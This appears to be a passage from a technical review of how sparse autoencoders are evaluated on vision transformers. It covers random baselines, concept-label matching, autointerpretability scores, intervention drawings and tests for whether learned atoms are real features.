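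But the soft-frozen baseline, which comes closest to full training, is not very random. If an atom starts in a random direction $\mathbf{r}$, and a real feature $\mathbf{f}$ is at right angles to it, the atom can become $0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{f}$ and stay within the limit. Its similarity with the real feature is then 0.6, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen atom can learn a great deal. The stricter baselines sometimes did clearly worse. For the JumpReLU type, the variance explained was 0.85 with full training, 0.79 with soft-frozen atoms, 0.60 with a frozen encoder and 0.58 with a frozen decoder.

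Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that in ordinary training, the loss levels off early, while the atoms are still close to their starting directions. They suggest the encoder may mostly be learning to choose from a large random dictionary. That would explain why different seeds give different atoms.

In a separate experiment, they generated artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. So a dictionary can copy data fairly well while missing most of what generated it. (TopK did best here but was among the least stable types on DINOv2, so stability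 and accuracy don't always go together.)

By the earlier rough formula, 20 active directions interfere by about 0.44 in the artificial data's 100 dimensions, compared with 0.16 in a vision transformer's 768. But Joseph and colleagues needed over 500 atoms per patch in CLIP, and at that density the interference would be worse than in the artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as proof that autoencoders fail.

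### Checking atoms against human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran a similar check on vision models. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs for which people have recorded 312 attributes such as belly pattern, and COCO, a set of photographs with labelled objects. They trained autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of whole images and looked for the atoms that best matched each label.

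They treat an atom as on or off for each image and compare it with the label using the F1 score, $2T/(2T + F + M)$, where $T$ counts the images with both the atom and the label, $F$ those with only the atom, and $M$ those with only the label. Because a dictionary may split one concept between several atoms, they also build groups of up to three. At each step they add the atom that best matches the labelled images not yet covered, stopping when the score no longer improves.

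Suppose only images 1 to 4 show striped bellies. One atom is on for images 1 and 2, which gives a score of $4/(4+0+2) = 0.67$. A second is on for images 3, 4 and 5, which gives $4/(4+1+2) = 0.57$. Together they cover all four striped bellies with one false positive, image 5, which gives $8/(8+1+0) = 0.89$.

A good match may still come from something that accompanies the label, such as the habitat of striped birds. So Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. For example, a bird's belly changes from solid to striped while its pose and the background stay the same. In the COCO pairs, one kind of object disappears. Their TAPAScore adds the increase in how often the atoms for the added attribute are on to the decrease in how often the atoms for the removed attribute are on. If the "striped" atoms always switch on and the "solid" atoms always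 switch off, the score is 2.

They compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. The monosemanticity score was nearly the same for all three, which is consistent with Korznikov and colleagues' criticism of common measures. Without training, the match with human labels was clearly worse and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero. This is good evidence that training an autoencoder on a vision model finds something that random weights do not.

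An untrained autoencoder is an easier baseline to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' handicapped versions, in which one part is still trained. Running those versions on the same image pairs would show whether the learned atoms matter or only the learned encoder. Klotz and colleagues also tested embeddings of whole images, so their result does not directly apply to atoms for patch tokens.

Larger dictionaries were not always better. On the bird photographs, TopK dictionaries matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 atoms, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. A larger dictionary gives the search more atoms that match a label by chance. The labels also limit the test. An atom for the shadows of dogs would fail even if it were a real feature of the model, because nobody labelled shadows.

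### Whether the name predicts the atom's activity

Labels also can't test a name that an analyst makes up after looking at pictures. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test from language models for this purpose, the autointerpretability score. It works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on patch tokens.
2. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid, and have LLaVA 1.5 describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
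3. Take the ten images on which an atom is most active. For five of them, give a language model the descriptions together with the atom's activations, rescaled from 0 to 10, and ask it to name the common concept.
4. Give a language model this name and the descriptions for the other five images and five random ones. Without seeing the activations, it predicts one for each of the 160 squares.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

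The name therefore has to fit images that were not used to choose it. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions, the average score in one set-up dropped from 0.35 to about zero, so the score depends on what the squares show.

To compare the score with human judgement, they asked people to do the same two tasks for two atoms, one active on branches and one on water. Of the 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers. People named the concepts much as the language model did, but predicted the activations less well. Their average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Over 14 images, human and machine scores correlated at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The study supports the score in principle, but it tested only two easily named atoms, so it provides little evidence about how well the score works for obscure ones.

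A name can also score well but be incomplete. The language model named one atom for green vegetation, and the name predicted its activations with a correlation of 0.76. But the examples it was given included a patch of blue and white sky with an activation of 6, equal to that of a leaf and higher than that of a patch of grass. In photographs of birds, a name that covers only part of the usual surroundings can still predict most of the atom's activity.

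A low score is ambiguous too. Each square covers a dozen or more patches, and its description leaves out much of what it shows, so an atom for a particular curve may score low because the descriptions omit that curve. Average scores for the 27 combinations of model, dataset and autoencoder ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared this score with six standard measures, including reconstruction, sparsity, the similarity between atoms and the monosemanticity score. None correlated strongly with it (above 0.6 or below −0.6), and only three pairs of the standard measures correlated strongly with each other. Two of those three correlations were in the opposite direction to what theory predicts. They conclude that no single measure can establish whether an autoencoder is interpretable.

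The conclusion is reasonable, but the calculations exaggerate the disagreement. One measure, the share of atom pairs that are ever active together, was at its maximum in 23 of the 27 combinations, so it hardly varied enough to correlate with anything. Chiaburu and colleagues also calculated the monosemanticity score with the formula as printed, which leaves the weights out of the denominator. The earlier atom for two parrots out of five images then scores 0.09 instead of 0.9. This formula penalises rarely active atoms, and in all nine comparisons the densest type of autoencoder did score highest and the sparsest lowest. With the weighted average, the two measures of interpretability might agree better.

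### Drawing what an atom changes

Even if a name perfectly predicts when an atom is active, it may not be the right name. If white tails and flight always appear together, "white tail" and "flying" predict the same activations. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, try to separate such properties by editing the tokens. They raise or lower the atom's amount on the patches where it is most active and leave the rest of each token unchanged. They then pass the edited tokens through the model's last layer and use a separate decoder to turn them into an image. The photographs that most activated one atom showed pale tails, but also suggested particular poses and birds in flight. Increasing that atom made the tail whiter, which favours naming it after the colour.

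Gu and colleagues tested whether such drawings help in general, using 1,000 atoms for each dataset and model. They showed GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence about an atom, then two new photographs. The vision model represents the two photographs similarly, but the atom's activation differs strongly between them. GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick the photograph with the higher activation, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for DINOv3.

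| Evidence about the atom | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Most active images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Most and least active images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, with drawings | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The written descriptions did worst on every dataset, which suggests that putting an atom into words loses information. Adding the least active images helped more than adding the drawings. The drawings improved results in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model, but by less than two percentage points each time.

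The drawings are also not a fully reliable record of what an atom does. For patch atoms, the atom responded in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. In the rest, the drawing was meant to show more of something, but the atom's activity did not rise. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limits of both the autoencoder and the decoder.

Atoms of the class token did better, at 87.0%. Since the decoder uses only patch tokens, the researchers traced each class-token atom back to the patch atoms that influenced it most and changed those together. Doing this for one class-token atom made car headlights taller and brighter in several photographs. This supports a name for the atom, but showing whether the model uses it requires checking how the model's later layers or answer respond.

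### Information that is present but unused

Even if an atom appears in every run, beats every random baseline and has an accurate name, the model might not use it. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that most of LLaVA's and Qwen's errors involve evidence that the model contains but does not use. Their lower bounds account for the probe sometimes detecting evidence that isn't there.

The bound rests on a comparison with damaged images. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, and $q$ the share in which the probe finds none. Veikherman and colleagues then add noise to the object in the same images, and the probe finds no evidence in a larger share, $q_-$. They assume that where evidence is truly missing, the probe finds nothing at least as often as it does on the noisy images. Errors with missing evidence make up $1 - \mu$ of the total, so

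$$q \ge (1 - \mu)\,q_- \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{q}{q_-}$$

For LLaVA, $q$ is 0.156, and the published bound of 77.5% implies that $q_-$ is about 0.69.

The assumption could fail for objects with a typical colour. If the tokens on a banana encode only that it is a banana, "yellow" may still rank above other colours, which would look like evidence that the model represented the colour when it had not. Noise hides the banana as well as its colour, so the test with noisy images would not reveal this error.

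Even with more attention on the object, three-quarters of the errors where evidence was detected remained. These results concern visual tokens inside a language model, so they don't show how much of CLIP's or DINOv2's own content goes unused. Information that the model doesn't use for one question may also matter for another. For example, "red" might have no effect on a wrong answer about a traffic light but affect the description of the same photograph.

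The best evidence that vision transformers use the concepts found in them, rather than merely containing them, comes from interventions on single atoms, such as Kim and colleagues' removal of atoms for spurious cues. This evidence is strong because removing the atoms changed the class scores, which shows that the model uses their directions. But the change doesn't show that the model treats each direction as one variable.

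### Telling a wrong name from an invented atom

One can test whether "wheel" is the wrong name for the atom by replacing a car's wheel with a dark plate of the same size and leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. If the atom stays active, the name is too narrow. If it is inactive for the plate but active for wheels of other colours and sizes, the name is probably right. Klotz and colleagues' image pairs already work this way, and the test requires no changes inside the model.

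Testing whether the atom is an artifact of the autoencoder is harder. In the earlier example, metal and round are the two coordinates and "wheel" is at $(0.6, 0.8)$. The token $(2, 2)$ could be described as a mixture of metal and round, or as mostly wheel. Removing everything in either description removes the same vector, so the model's response can't show which description is correct.

Changing "metal" and "round" without changing "wheel" could decide between them. Moving the token by $(0.8, -0.6)$ gives $(2.8, 1.4)$, which has more "metal" and less "round", but its dot product with "wheel" stays at $0.6 \times 2.8 + 0.8 \times 1.4 = 2.8$. The score for "car" should hardly change if later layers use only "wheel" to recognise cars. It should change if they use "metal" and "round" separately, unless they weight the two in the same proportions as the wheel atom. In that case the model in effect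 computes "wheel", and the atom is real.

The same experiment needs two comparison groups: atoms that reappear in most training runs and atoms from a frozen random decoder. If the recurring atoms pass much more often than the random ones, training has found variables that the model uses. If both groups pass equally often, the test is detecting a property of almost any direction in the space, and the atoms could still be products of the method.
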